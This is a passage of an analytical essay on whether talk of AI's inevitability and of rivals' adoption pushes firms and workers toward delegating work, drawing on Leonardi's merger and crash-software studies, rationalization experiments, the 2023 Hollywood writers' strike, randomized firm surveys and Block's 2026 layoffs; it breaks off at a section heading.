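The missile gap frightened people into doing more, but a claim about technology can also persuade people to do less, by convincing them that objecting is useless. In the model of two firms, delegation rose sharply once the people who might have struck or protested gave up. It is hard to establish whether real workers give up like this, because people who never object leave few records. Some of the best field evidence comes from Paul Leonardi, an American researcher on technology at work, who has studied the "discourse of inevitability" in two company mergers and a car maker's engineering department. He uses the term for talk that makes the effects of a technology look settled in advance.

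### Two mergers and their critics

*Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers* (Leonardi and Jackson, 2004) draws on nearly 250 news articles from 1998 to 2002, along with speeches and press releases, about two deals. Qwest, a young company laying fibre-optic cable, bought the telephone company US West for $40 billion, and AOL, which sold internet access, bought the media company Time Warner. Analysts thought that Qwest and US West had incompatible technology and staff, and campaigners feared that AOL Time Warner would control too much of what Americans read and watched.

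The executives replied by talking about technology. One Qwest board member said of fibre optics, "We can't do anything to change it." Qwest's chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, compared the internet to the printing press and described customers who had not gone online "yet". At AOL and Time Warner, executives said that the television, the telephone and the computer were already converging, so it made sense for the companies that served them to combine. Leonardi and Jackson found it odd that convergence was supposed to happen anyway and yet needed these two companies to merge. Mechanize's essay is odd in the same way, since it calls on engineers to speed up something it says is inevitable.

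Leonardi and Jackson borrowed the term "discursive closure" from the communication scholar Stanley Deetz for ways of talking that end an argument without answering it. One of Deetz's mechanisms, "pacification", fits the mergers well. A critic asks whether a deal will harm competition, which regulators can prevent by blocking the merger. The executive's reply, that the digital economy is coming, sounds relevant but moves the discussion to a trend that nobody could change.

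The newspaper articles show what executives said, but not whether it silenced anybody. Leonardi and Jackson had to imagine what US West's employees would have liked to say, because few people at either company spoke publicly. Both mergers went ahead, but the shareholders and regulators who approved them had other reasons, including Qwest's inflated share price, which helped it buy a much older company with 25 million customers. The talk of inevitability may have served only to justify deals that the executives already wanted.

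Five years later, Leonardi and Jackson (2009) returned to US West in *Technological Grounding* and found that its employees still objected. Former US West staff accused Qwest of caring only about "how many dollars they can show on the bottom line", and Qwest's executives more or less agreed, describing this as the difference between the new economy and the old. A Qwest spokesperson said that US West people who would neither adapt nor leave would be asked to go. Many left soon after the merger. Qwest shut US West's research laboratory, dropped its history from the company website, and had eliminated nearly 12,800 jobs by the end of 2001. Although US West had brought nearly all of the combined company's revenue, its managers had lost control of the business. The employees had not become resigned to the change, but Qwest did not need their agreement.

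The executives were right that the internet would spread, but they mistakenly or deceptively treated that forecast as settling what one company should do. Qwest posted a loss of $3.3 billion shortly after the merger's first anniversary, and AOL and Time Warner separated in 2009. Similarly, even if AI does spread through medicine, it doesn't follow that a particular hospital must let it decide which patients to see first.

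In *Indeterminacy and the Discourse of Inevitability in International Technology Management*, published between these two studies, Leonardi (2008) argues more generally that a technology's effects on a workplace are open, because they depend on the people there as well as on the machine. Talk of inevitability makes the outcome look fixed, and managers can use this to get the outcome they want while marginalising everybody else. The argument is plausible, but it is a theory of what such talk might do.

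### Two groups of crash engineers

Leonardi came closest to testing it at a large American car maker that he calls Autoworks. Its crash engineers run computer simulations of collisions to see how well a car's structure protects the people inside. Building a simulation is tedious, and interpreting the results takes skill. In August 2005 the company introduced CrashLab, a program that automated much of the building and some of the reporting, so that engineers could spend more time on analysis. Engineers who adopted CrashLab would be delegating work they had done by hand, though the program was not AI in today's sense.

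Leonardi (2009), in *Why Do People Reject New Technologies and Stymie Organizational Changes*, describes what happened in the Piston Group, drawing on 64 sessions of three to five hours, each spent watching one engineer at work. Managers there could not order anyone to use CrashLab, so they promoted it by emphasizing its speed. The engineers liked the idea, and 59 of the 66 in the division who ran simulations signed up for training. One said that CrashLab could cut out a lot of busy work.

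The engineers then tried CrashLab on real work. It wrote the instructions for each simulation in an unfamiliar form, which made errors hard to find, and the engineers already spent about 17% of their time looking for errors. One complained that with an automatic tool "you've lost some control over the process". Their graphing program couldn't read CrashLab's reports, so they had to retype the figures. Some of the complaints were false. One engineer told another that CrashLab could not handle models split across several files, which it could, and his colleague had no easy way to check. Fifty weeks after the launch, Leonardi interviewed the engineers he had observed. In 87% of the interviews they described CrashLab as a tool for setting up models, and in 93% of those they criticised it in that role. Most said they would stop using it, although they had wanted the change it was supposed to bring.

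Leonardi's 2012 book, *Car Crashes Without Cars*, compares the first group with a second, the Strut Group in the truck department. According to Guth's (2013) review of the book, the people who introduced CrashLab to the Strut Group instead presented it as inevitable. The engineers learned very little from this about what CrashLab was for, so they tried it on various tasks, found that it built models efficiently when they combined it with their other software, and settled on a common way of using it. They ended up spending less time on setup and more on analysis, as the company had hoped.

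The Strut engineers, who heard that the tool was inevitable, delegated to it, while the Piston engineers, who heard that it was efficient, took the work back. This is probably the most direct evidence that an inevitability claim can hasten delegation, but the Strut engineers don't seem to have delegated out of resignation. On Guth's account, nobody wore them down. The likelier explanation is that a promise of speed is easy to check. The Piston engineers checked it and found it false for their work. A frustrating week with the software can't refute the claim that it is coming, so the Strut engineers had no broken promise to resent and more reason to keep experimenting.

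This worked out well for the company because CrashLab proved useful to people who kept using it. The same patience would waste money on a tool that had no good use. A firm that buys an AI system to save 30% on customer service may cancel when the saving doesn't appear, but if its directors think everyone will be using such systems in five years, they have a reason to keep paying.

Leonardi did not assign the two messages at random. The groups worked in different departments, on different vehicles, with different people introducing the software, and any of these could explain part of the contrast. With only two groups, the effects of these differences cannot be separated from the effect of the message.

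### Sour grapes and speed limits

Psychologists can separate them, but in settings simpler than a workplace. They tell some people that an outcome is certain or likely, tell others that it is doubtful, and compare how the two groups feel about it.

In the week before the 2000 American presidential election, Kay, Jimenez and Jost surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University for *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002). Each questionnaire opened with a forecast attributed to a group of experts, and the forecasts ranged from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. Respondents then rated how desirable each man's victory would be. Republicans rated Gore more favourably, and Bush less favourably, the likelier a Gore victory seemed. Democrats also rated Gore less favourably when he seemed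 to be losing, but they rated Bush only slightly more favourably. People without a party showed no clear shift either way.

In a second experiment, 203 Stanford students read that tuition fees had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of rising or falling, by a large or a small amount. Students minded a large rise less when it was more likely, and wanted a large cut less when it was less likely. The likelihood of a small change had no such effect. In both experiments, the people with the most at stake adjusted their feelings the most, and with AI those are the workers whose jobs are in question. But people can dislike an outcome less and still oppose it, as the Republicans who warmed to Gore presumably did when they voted for Bush.

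Ten years later, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) found a condition under which people do the reverse. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, they told 76 students that experts recommended lower speed limits in cities. One group read only this. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with students who read only the recommendation, those who thought the law was certain were more favourable to lower limits, and those who thought it was merely likely were less favourable. Both effects came from the students who drove most.

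The second experiment concerned a ban on using a phone while driving and had 258 American participants. Some read that the ban would apply in the United States and others that it would apply in India, so that Laurin and colleagues could check that people weren't simply inferring that a ban must be good if it was certain to take effect. Americans who expected a ban at home attached less importance to using a phone at the wheel if the ban was certain, and more if it was only probable. It made no difference whether the chance of officials rejecting the ban was "quite small" or "reasonable", so even a slight doubt was enough to reverse the effect.

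The samples are small and some of the effects only just reach statistical significance, so the exact pattern may not hold up. It also fits poorly with the earlier work. An 80% chance of higher fees is a probable restriction, so according to the 2012 findings it should have angered the Stanford students instead of reconciling them to it. One possible reason is that the later questionnaires drew attention to a vote that could go the other way, while the earlier ones gave only a number. If that is right, whether people defy a restriction depends less on the stated odds than on whether they can see who might still stop it.

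This would explain why "inevitable" is a more useful word than "likely" to someone who wants no opposition to AI. It would also mean that a confident forecast that leaves visible room for doubt can provoke the resistance it was meant to discourage. Opponents of AI face a similar choice of words. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* discusses a lecture that Senator Bernie Sanders released in October 2025 under the title "AI could wipe out the working class". Saying "will" instead of "could" might have produced more despair than anger.

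In a third set of studies, conducted outside the laboratory, Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, surveyed people shortly before and after a change took effect: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a partial smoking ban in Ontario, and the start of Donald Trump's presidency. In each case people viewed the new situation more favourably once it was real than when they were only expecting it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, even people who had wanted another president, or who thought Trump had performed badly at the inauguration, shifted in the same direction. The shift varies by issue. In a later article, *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, the association noted that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court recognised them, while the court's decision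 on same-sex marriage moved opinion less.

Everyone Laurin surveyed already expected the change, yet they became more accepting once it took effect. This suggests that predicting a change wins people over less than making it does. An employer may gain more acceptance of an AI system by installing it than by announcing for a year that it is unavoidable. None of these studies concerned AI or paid work, though, and they mostly measured attitudes, which can differ from behavior, as when someone feels better about a change but still votes against it, or is furious but does nothing.

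### The Hollywood writers

On 2 May 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, about 11,500 film and television writers went on strike. They had already heard many predictions about AI. In March, Goldman Sachs had estimated that AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation, and writing was the most obvious use of the new chatbots. If forecasts like this made workers resigned to AI, writers should have shown it early.

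The Writers Guild of America had asked that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that studios not use its output as source material, and that they not train AI on scripts written under the union's contract. The studios, which bargain jointly through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, rejected the proposal and offered an annual meeting to discuss advances in technology. They said that the subject was complicated and needed more discussion, and that the existing contract already defined a writer as a person. They did not argue that AI was unstoppable. But an annual meeting would have kept the writers informed while leaving the studios free to adopt what they liked.

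In August the studios moved. They offered to agree that text produced by AI would not count as literary material and that its use would not reduce a writer's pay or credit. The strike ended on 27 September, after 148 days, and 99% of the members who voted approved the new contract. Its terms on AI were narrower than a ban:

| Question | Terms of the 2023 contract |
|---|---|
| Can AI count as a writer? | No. Its text is neither literary material nor source material |
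| Can a studio give a writer text produced by AI? | Yes, but it must disclose where the text came from |
| Can a studio require a writer to use AI? | No |
| Can a writer choose to use AI? | Yes, if the studio consents |
| Can studios train AI on writers' scripts? | Left open. The union reserved the right to argue that they cannot |

The first row matters most because writing a new script pays more than rewriting someone else's and gives the writer a stronger claim to credit. Without the clause, a studio could have had a chatbot produce a bad draft and then hired a writer at the lower rate to fix it. Under the contract, the studio may still generate the draft, but it saves little because it has to pay and credit the writer as if the draft did not exist.

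In terms of the model, this reduces m, the gain from delegating while rivals do not. The contract also reduces d, the loss from holding back while rivals delegate, because it binds all the major studios at once. A studio that agreed to such terms alone would have had to worry about cheaper competitors, but now no member of the alliance can undercut another by replacing its writers. This makes the argument that "our rivals will do it anyway" much weaker. The argument still works for a studio that sees its real rivals as independent producers, foreign companies or people who make videos with AI at home, since none of them have signed the contract.

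### Why the writers could hold out

A single body represented the writers, and nearly 98% of those voting had authorised a strike. The writers could also stop production, since studios can't film scripts that nobody has written. When the actors joined them on strike in July, almost all filming stopped. Engineers at Autoworks could individually ignore a program, but US West employees had no say over the merger, which was up to owners and regulators.

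The deadline was partly luck, because the writers' previous contract expired on 1 May 2023, a date fixed in 2020, before anyone had used ChatGPT. The union was already likely to strike over pay from streaming and the shrinking number of writers on each programme, so it could add AI to its demands. A strike over AI alone would have been much harder to call. The union was also bargaining before studios had reorganised their work around the technology. If Laurin is right about what happens when changes become real, more people would have accepted the technology a few years later, including the union's own members.

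The union also made specific demands. Hollywood contracts already had rules about who counts as a writer and what counts as source material, and the union asked how each rule would apply to AI. The two parties had to decide that between them, and a forecast about the technology could not settle it. A demand to "stop AI" would have been easy to dismiss as opposition to the inevitable.

Another possible explanation is that the studios gave up little. The chatbots of 2023 wrote poor scripts, and American copyright law did not protect text without a human author, so studios had their own reasons to keep people involved. They could give up more by making the same concession as the technology improves, and the contract ran only until 1 May 2026. The 2023 result shows that workers can win terms on a technology before their employers depend on it, but it is weaker evidence about what they can win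 afterwards.

The clauses did not guarantee work either. By the union's count, the number of television writing jobs fell by 42% in the 2023–24 season. Most of that decline had other causes, chiefly the end of the streaming companies' spending boom and the strike itself. But a rule about how studios may use AI in a writers' room does not help a writer whose programme they have cancelled. The dispute over AI training also moved outside the contract. In December 2024 the union urged the studios to sue technology companies that had trained on its members' scripts, and in June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, an image-generation company, for copying their characters.

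Some critics think that bargaining over terms concedes too much. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat talk of inevitability as part of the sales pitch and encourage people to refuse products built on it. Refusal has the advantage over a negotiated clause that it doesn't accept that the technology must come in on some terms. But a freelance translator who turns down AI work bears the whole loss, and clients go to somebody else. The writers avoided this by refusing together. Individual refusals may still matter if others see them, since Laurin and colleagues' results suggest that people resist more readily when an outcome is visibly in doubt.

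### Believing that it is coming, and believing that nothing can be done

The first of the four tests, whether people believed the claim, needs to be split in two for these cases. Many of the writers clearly believed that studios would want to use AI, or they would not have struck over it, but they did not believe that studios could use it on any terms they chose. Only the belief that employers can set any terms they choose leads to resignation, and a survey that asks workers whether they expect AI to change their jobs will not detect it. US West's employees seem to have rejected Qwest's account of the future altogether, but this had no effect. The Strut engineers apparently accepted that CrashLab was coming, but nobody recorded whether they would otherwise have objected.

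Only the crash software case offers a comparison for judging whether the claims changed decisions, and it is a rough one. Without the talk of inevitability, the Strut Group might well have done what the Piston Group did. The mergers would very probably have happened with some other justification. In the writers' case, fear of AI helped restrict its use. It added a demand to a strike that streaming pay had already made likely, and the studios went from offering a meeting to accepting enforceable limits.

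Only the engineers delegated anything as a result. The mergers changed who ran the companies, and layoffs followed, but there is no sign that machines took over the work. The writers' contract limited delegation but did not forbid it.

The last test is whether a decision made the claim truer for other people. There is no evidence that the Strut Group's success at Autoworks persuaded any other group. In Hollywood, the writers' example probably made AI seem less inevitable to others. The actors settled that November on terms that required consent and payment for digital replicas of performers, and video game performers later went on strike mainly over AI. These unions share employers and members with the writers and might have made the same demands anyway. They were also better placed than most workers to copy the writers, since few people who hear that AI will take over their work have a contract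 about to expire.

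## Experiments that told managers about rivals and about job losses

Leonardi could not separate the effect of what the crash engineers heard from the effect of the departments they worked in. Choosing at random who hears a message removes this problem, because any other difference between the groups is then due to chance. Since 2024 economists have run several such experiments on AI, mostly by adding questions to large business surveys. They told some managers how many of their rivals use AI, or what it may do to jobs, and compared their plans with those of managers who were not told.

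### Why rivals adopt at the same time

When two insurers in the same city buy software to settle claims within a few months of each other, the second may have copied the first, or both may have responded to a lower price, a visit from the same salesman or a shortage of clerks. Rivals sell to the same customers, hire from the same workers and read the same trade press, so they would tend to adopt at about the same time even if each ignored the others. Studying more firms would measure more precisely how closely they move together, but it wouldn't show whether they copy each other.

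Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, tried to get around this problem with data on listed American firms. Ju measured the technological pressure on a firm by comparing its rivals' research spending over five years with its own, giving close competitors the most weight. Ju then measured the firm's investment in AI by the share of its employees with AI skills on LinkedIn, and its talk about that investment by the wording of its annual reports and earnings calls. Firms under more pressure invested more and talked more, but the talk grew more than the investment, a gap Ju calls "AI washing".

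To address common causes, Ju used the tax credits that American states give for research. A credit in one state leads firms there to do more research, for reasons unrelated to competitors elsewhere. The gap between a firm's talk and its investment still widened when its rivals gained from such credits. This makes a common cause less likely, but the pressure came from what rivals did rather than from claims. A rival that spends more on research may build a better product and take customers, and a firm may be reacting to that loss.

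Ju's finding about talk may matter more for race claims than the finding about investment. If firms under pressure exaggerate their use of AI, their competitors hear about more adoption than there is and may feel more pressure themselves. Some firms have exaggerated. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission took action against two investment advisers for overstating how they used AI. But Ju did not test whether rivals believe such exaggerations. Testing whether belief alone changes what a firm does requires changing what its managers believe about rivals while the rivals stay the same.

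### What Italian firms thought their rivals were doing

*The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run through the Bank of Italy's annual survey of firms with at least 20 employees. About 3,080 firms answered the experiment's questions between February and May 2025. The owner or chief executive usually responds in smaller firms, and the finance chief in larger ones. Each firm first guessed what share of firms of its sector and size used AI or robots. The researchers then told a random half the true share, calculated from the previous year's survey for 22 combinations of sector and size. Finally, every firm forecast how many rivals would use these technologies by 2027 and described its own plans for robots, generative AI (which produces text and images) and predictive AI (which makes forecasts from data).

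Firms greatly underestimated how advanced their rivals were. The average guess of the share using the technology was 24.6 percentage points too low, and 93% of firms guessed at least 2.5 points too low. The figure treated as correct also counted firms that had said they would start using the technology by December 2024, some of which presumably did not. That could explain a few points of the gap, but hardly all of it.

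These guesses fit poorly with the idea that talk of a race drives adoption. More than two years after the release of ChatGPT, most Italian managers still believed that few of their competitors were using AI or robots. Firms that had not heard the true share expected only 19.3% of their rivals to use either by 2027, yet about half of them planned to use AI themselves. Their plans probably did not come from a belief that most of their rivals were about to adopt it. A director may still fear one strong competitor while expecting the rest not to adopt AI, but the survey did not ask about that.

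The table shows what changed when firms learned the true share. The last column gives the probability of a change at least that large if the information had no effect.

| Answer about 2027 | Firms not told | Change among firms told | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rivals expected to use AI or robots | 19.3% | +8.1 points | below 0.1% |
| Firm plans to use robots | 37.6% | +6.7 points | 2.9% |
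| Firm plans to use predictive AI | 48.1% | +2.1 points | 51.5% |
| Firm plans to use generative AI | 52.2% | −0.2 points | 95.5% |

The news raised the number of firms planning to use robots by more than a sixth and had no detectable effect on plans for AI. The share planning to use robots rose by 11.2 percentage points among the half of firms that had underestimated their rivals most, and by 3.4 points among the rest, a rise that could easily be due to chance.

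Cullen and colleagues estimate that a firm becomes 0.704 percentage points more likely to adopt robots for each additional percentage point of rivals it expects to adopt them. In the two-firm model this slope is d − m, the loss from lagging minus the gain from leading. It is positive, so the choices are strategic complements, but it is below 1, so each round of adoption is smaller than the last and there is no tipping point. If something pushes an extra 1% of firms to buy robots, their rivals add about 0.7%, those firms' rivals add 0.5%, and the total settles at around 3.4%. These estimates imply that a false alarm about rivals would raise adoption only while people believed it, although a factory that had already installed robots would be unlikely to remove them. The spread also depends on firms noticing what their rivals do, which these firms had largely failed to do.

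A firm may follow its rivals because it fears losing to them, or because their choice suggests that the technology works. Pre-emptive delegation comes from fear. If fear were the main reason, news about rivals should matter least to firms that face little competition. Cullen and colleagues found that such news had slightly larger effects in markets that a few firms dominate and among firms with high profit margins, but these differences could be chance. This suggests that some of the response is ordinary learning, which would be a sensible reason to buy a robot even without talk of a race.

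### Whether AI is different from robots

Cullen and colleagues suggest two reasons why firms' AI plans did not change. About half the firms already planned to use AI, which left fewer to persuade. Robots are also an established technology that many firms use heavily, so news that rivals have them is a clear warning, whereas many firms were only experimenting with AI in early 2025. They also stress that the estimates are imprecise and are consistent with increases of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 for generative AI, about the size of the effect on robots.

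The question itself may be a third reason, because firms learned a single figure for the share of rivals using "AI or robots." A metalworking firm would naturally have read this as news about robots, which 46% of firms in its sector already had.

A later experiment by some of the same economists covered AI alone. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, analysed answers from 3,316 firms in twelve countries to a survey run by the European Central Bank and the European Commission at the end of 2025. These firms also underestimated their rivals, by 14 points for similar firms in their own country and 7 points for similar firms in Germany, France and Italy. Firms that learned the true figures planned to put 10.13% of their investment over the next year into AI, against 8.33% for the rest, an increase of about a fifth that is very unlikely to be due to chance. So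 the Italian result does not show that managers ignore their rivals when they decide about AI. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Competing in the Dark*, a summary of the Italian study for executives, predicted that AI would follow the same pattern as robots as it matured, and this had apparently happened by the end of 2025.

The effect came almost entirely from news about firms in the same country. Firms in all twelve countries believed that German, French and Italian companies invested more in AI than companies in their own country did, but this was true for only five of the countries. Learning how much these foreign companies actually invested had no clear effect on firms' plans. A warning that German companies are pulling ahead may therefore have little effect on a Portuguese company, even within a single market. The response to domestic rivals was about twice as strong among small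 firms as among large ones, and stronger in markets with many competitors. This fits fear of competition better than the Italian pattern did, but Baumann and colleagues warn that the estimates for some of these subgroups are unreliable.

The minority of firms that had overestimated their domestic rivals' investment tended instead to reduce their own planned spending when they learned the real figure. Exaggerated beliefs about rivals therefore seem to raise spending on AI, and accurate figures can undo part of the increase.

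Theory also gives reasons to expect rivals' adoption to discourage a firm from adopting AI. In *AI Adoption in a Competitive Market* (Gans, 2022), a firm uses AI to predict demand, so that it can produce more when prices will be high and less when they will be low. As more firms do this, supply follows demand more closely, prices swing less, and a good prediction is worth less, which makes adoption a strategic substitute. In an example with two equally likely levels of demand, the gain from adopting falls from 0.0625 in the model's units for the first firm to 0.028 when nearly every firm has adopted. Under other assumptions, in which output responds strongly to extra labour, adopters push prices down and hurt everyone else. The European results suggest that on average the pressure to keep up outweighs the shrinking gain, but Gans may still be right about software used mainly to forecast sales.

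All these results concern plans, but Menkhoff's *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (2025) has evidence on what firms did afterwards. According to the trial's registration, *Firms' AI Adoption* (2024), one group of German firms read in June 2024 about studies showing large productivity gains from generative AI, and another read how many firms in their own industry had adopted AI. The messages made firms think AI was more productive. A year later, they had also made firms more likely to be using AI if the respondent had a lot of authority over decisions. This supports the claim that information can change what firms do, but mainly by persuading people that the technology works.

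News of rivals' adoption also led firms that already used AI to cut their prices, and it made firms that did not use AI more optimistic about their business. A firm afraid of being left behind should become less optimistic, so the optimism looks more like a sign that firms learned AI is profitable than a sign of panic. The price cuts may still cause fear later, because a firm without AI loses more when its competitors charge less.

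### Managers who watched a video about job losses

Many public claims about AI concern workers more than rivals. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) tested how managers react to such claims in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*. On 24 and 25 November 2025 they recruited 1,995 people in the United States and Britain who supervise at least one employee, and showed each of them one of three two-minute videos. One described research on how much AI raises productivity. Another described how AI may displace workers, using economic studies and a newspaper article about chief executives who predicted that AI would wipe out jobs. The third, for comparison, gave neutral facts about AI companies. The managers then said how likely they were to expand AI in their teams, whether they would argue for more or less of it at work, and whether they expected to hire or cut staff.

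The video about job losses reduced managers' intention to adopt AI by 0.40 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) and their willingness to argue for it by 0.44. About two in three managers who watched it scored below the comparison group's average; without an effect, about half would have. The video about productivity had no effect on average, and Merritt and colleagues can rule out an average effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Most managers already liked AI, and about three-quarters said their teams used it at least a few times a week, so they had little to learn from the video. It did make managers whose teams rarely used AI more willing to argue for it, by about 0.2 standard deviations.

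The managers who heard about job losses wanted less AI and also planned to employ fewer people. Their staffing intentions fell by 0.2 standard deviations, mostly among the Americans. If they had thought of AI simply as a cheaper substitute for staff, they would have wanted more of it along with fewer people.

The video made managers think AI was less beneficial and more risky, according to what they told Merritt and colleagues afterwards. These changes in belief explain most of the retreat from AI but little of the fall in staffing plans. Merritt and colleagues suspect that the video made managers more uncertain in general, and that the managers responded by postponing whatever they could.

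The forecast that AI will displace workers looks partly self-defeating, because hearing it makes the managers who would have to adopt AI reluctant to do so. But the predicted job losses may still happen, because a manager who hires nobody helps to reduce employment even if no machine does the work. The reasons executives give for actual job cuts raise the same possibility on a larger scale.

### Why the two kinds of message pull in opposite directions

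The European and Italian experiments told firms that their rivals were further ahead than they thought. In the two-firm model, this raises p, the expected share of rivals who delegate, and so increases delegation. The video about job losses contained no news about rivals but made AI look riskier and less useful, which raises c, the cost of delegating, and lowers the gain. The two results can therefore both be right. A chief executive who says that AI will replace half the workforce and that every competitor is already doing it sends both messages.

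The audiences also differed. A senior executive or owner usually answers the Italian and European surveys, and gains if the firm saves on wages. A supervisor gains much less, and may lose a team, some status or a job. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, give some support to this explanation. They told German employers in tax advice and auditing how much of their profession's work machines could do. The employers became more aware of the risk to jobs, especially routine ones, but did not change their short-run hiring plans, and reported stronger intentions to adopt AI and train staff. They seem to have taken the information as an opportunity. The wording may matter too, since a figure for tasks that software can do is less upsetting than a video about displaced workers.

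The effect of the supervisors' reluctance depends on how much power they have. The Piston Group was powerful enough to drop CrashLab, but US West's employees had too little power to affect the merger. Merritt and colleagues call middle managers "gatekeepers" and are probably right that a hostile manager can slow a project, but nobody in their experiment had to refuse an instruction.

The video's wording may also explain some of the reaction. It was about AI's potential to displace workers, which leaves the outcome open. If Laurin and colleagues' speed-limit results apply here, a video that called displacement inevitable might have produced less resistance. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

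### From answers to delegation

People who say they plan to adopt AI are not bound to do it. Apart from Menkhoff's German firms, all the main results come from answers that people gave minutes after reading a figure or watching a video. Some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. Cullen and colleagues think this unlikely in Italy, because people eager to please would have raised their plans for AI as well as for robots. This argument is weaker for Merritt's managers, since the productivity video may have failed only because they were already enthusiastic. They were recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants, and paid $4.40 for about 22 minutes. Their answers are better evidence of a change in mood than of a change in policy.

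Firms can also adopt AI without delegating decisions to it. These surveys count a firm as an AI user whether it tries a chatbot for drafting letters or lets software decide which customers get credit. When Baumann and colleagues asked AI users for their two main reasons for using it, improving core processes made up 28% of the choices and cutting staff costs 12%. Their experiment mainly changed how much firms planned to spend, with no clear effect on whether they invested at all. Higher spending may lead to more delegation, but the survey did not measure what the money bought.

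The messages also differed from the claims that people make in public. A central bank's figure for the share of similar firms using AI is accurate and modest, and the bank isn't trying to sell anything. A software company that warns that slow firms will die is exaggerating to win customers. Managers might discount the warning because of who makes it, though the players in Evdokimov and Garfagnini's laboratory experiment did not. Or it might frighten managers more than a statistic would, because it is vivid.

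The dates of these experiments matter more for AI than for robots. The Italian firms answered in the spring of 2025, and the European firms and the managers answered at the end of that year, before the most capable systems of 2026 appeared. Cullen and colleagues' explanation that firms were only experimenting with AI has probably become less true since then. Better systems could also make race claims matter less, because a firm that can see software doing the work no longer needs to guess whether its rivals will use it. The reaction to news of job losses could be stronger or weaker now, because the threat is more believable but more managers depend on the tools.

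### What a better experiment would look like

The Italian team, Cullen and colleagues, hope to survey the same firms again. According to *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, their entry in the American Economic Association's trial registry, they also intend to link the answers to value-added tax records. These could show whether a firm that said it would buy robots later bought from a company that sells them. Delegation to AI would be harder to detect this way, because a software invoice looks the same whether people use the software every hour or never.

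A more direct test would study trades in which firms compete locally, such as accountants, letting agents or dental practices, and randomly assign each town one of three messages. Owners in the first group of towns would hear a real quotation from the head of an AI company, saying that firms which do not adopt AI will go under. Owners in the second group would learn how many local competitors already let AI do a particular job. Owners in the third would learn the same figure for firms in a distant region. The distant firms' choices are about as informative about whether the software works, but those firms are not competitors. If owners respond more to the figure for local competitors than to the figure for distant firms, the difference measures how much they fear local competition.

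The researchers would return after one and two years to record which tasks the firms had handed over and whether anybody checked the results. Software logs and payroll records would be better evidence than the owners' recollections. The researchers would also ask owners, before and after the message, how often they expected the software to make mistakes. An owner who delegated more without becoming more confident in the software would have delegated pre-emptively.

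Some owners in each town would not hear the claim, and their later behavior would show whether its effect spreads. If they also began to delegate because they saw treated competitors doing so, the forecast would have helped cause what it predicted, even among people who never heard it. None of the existing experiments ran this fourth test.

Such an experiment would need about 4,400 firms for each message to reliably detect a rise from 50% to 53% in the share of firms using AI for some task, and more if whole towns received the same message. The Italian survey had roughly 1,500 firms in each half, too few to distinguish a modest effect on AI plans from no effect.

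Even then, owners in the firms that received no message would have heard race talk for years, so the experiment would measure only the effect of one more warning. The most useful addition would be a message giving the true figure to owners who overestimate how many competitors have handed the work over. If they then handed over less themselves, that would show that their exaggerated beliefs had been leading them to hand over more. The European firms that cut their planned spending after learning the real figures responded in much this way, but they were a small minority at the end of 2025. The researchers would first have to find enough owners who overestimate their competitors in this way.

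## Job cuts made in expectation of AI

The managers in the randomised experiments only described their plans. Meanwhile, some companies were dismissing thousands of people and giving AI as the reason. Block, the American payments company that owns Square and Cash App, is a useful case because its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced job cuts and made a forecast about other companies in the same letter. Block has since published detailed results, so we can check some of what Dorsey said about AI, though less of what he said about other companies.

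### The letter of 26 February

In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, Dorsey told investors that the company would shrink from more than 10,000 people to just under 6,000. One reason he gave was that a much smaller team using Block's own AI tools could do more and do it better. He also wrote that most companies were late to realise this, that the majority would "make similar structural changes" within a year, and that he would rather get there on his own terms "than be forced into it reactively". Payments Dive reported that he told analysts on a call, "I wanted to get ahead of it."

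Dorsey did not say what would force the cuts. It would most likely be competition: if a payments company with 6,000 people can charge merchants less, one with 10,000 has to cut too, in a hurry and with less money for severance. If so, the letter makes both parts of an "adopt or be undercut" claim, that most rivals will move and that slow companies will suffer. But Dorsey also said that the tools already worked. A firm whose software saves it 4,000 salaries would cut those jobs regardless of what it expected its rivals to do.

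Block's two most senior people describe the decision differently. Burleigh (2026), in *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process*, recounts what Dorsey told a podcast. He and his colleagues tried new AI models over the Christmas holidays and came back convinced that the company had to change. They then asked how few people Block needed to keep its services running, to satisfy its regulators, and to keep its promises to investors while rebuilding itself around AI. It took three weeks to go from the idea to carrying it out. They left some spare staff in case they had made mistakes, "Which we did," Dorsey said. (The two models that Burleigh names came out in February 2026, so either the models or the date must be wrong.)

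Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance and operations chief, told Fortune that the cut was "a two-year journey" and "not an overnight decision". In *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026), she pointed to Goose, an AI agent that Block had built and used internally for about 18 months, and said that output per engineer had risen 40% since September. Her account is compatible with Dorsey's if the three weeks of deciding came after two years of preparation. The two accounts differ over what set off the cut, which Dorsey attributes to a sudden jump in what the models could do.

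If each engineer produces 40% more, as Ahuja reported, a company can produce the same amount with about 29% fewer engineers. To produce the same amount after a 40% cut like Block's, each remaining person has to produce about 67% more. So even in engineering, where AI tools were strongest, the gain Block had measured by February was too small to make up for the cut. Block must have been expecting further improvement, planning to do less, or cutting people it had not needed.

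### Too many people to begin with

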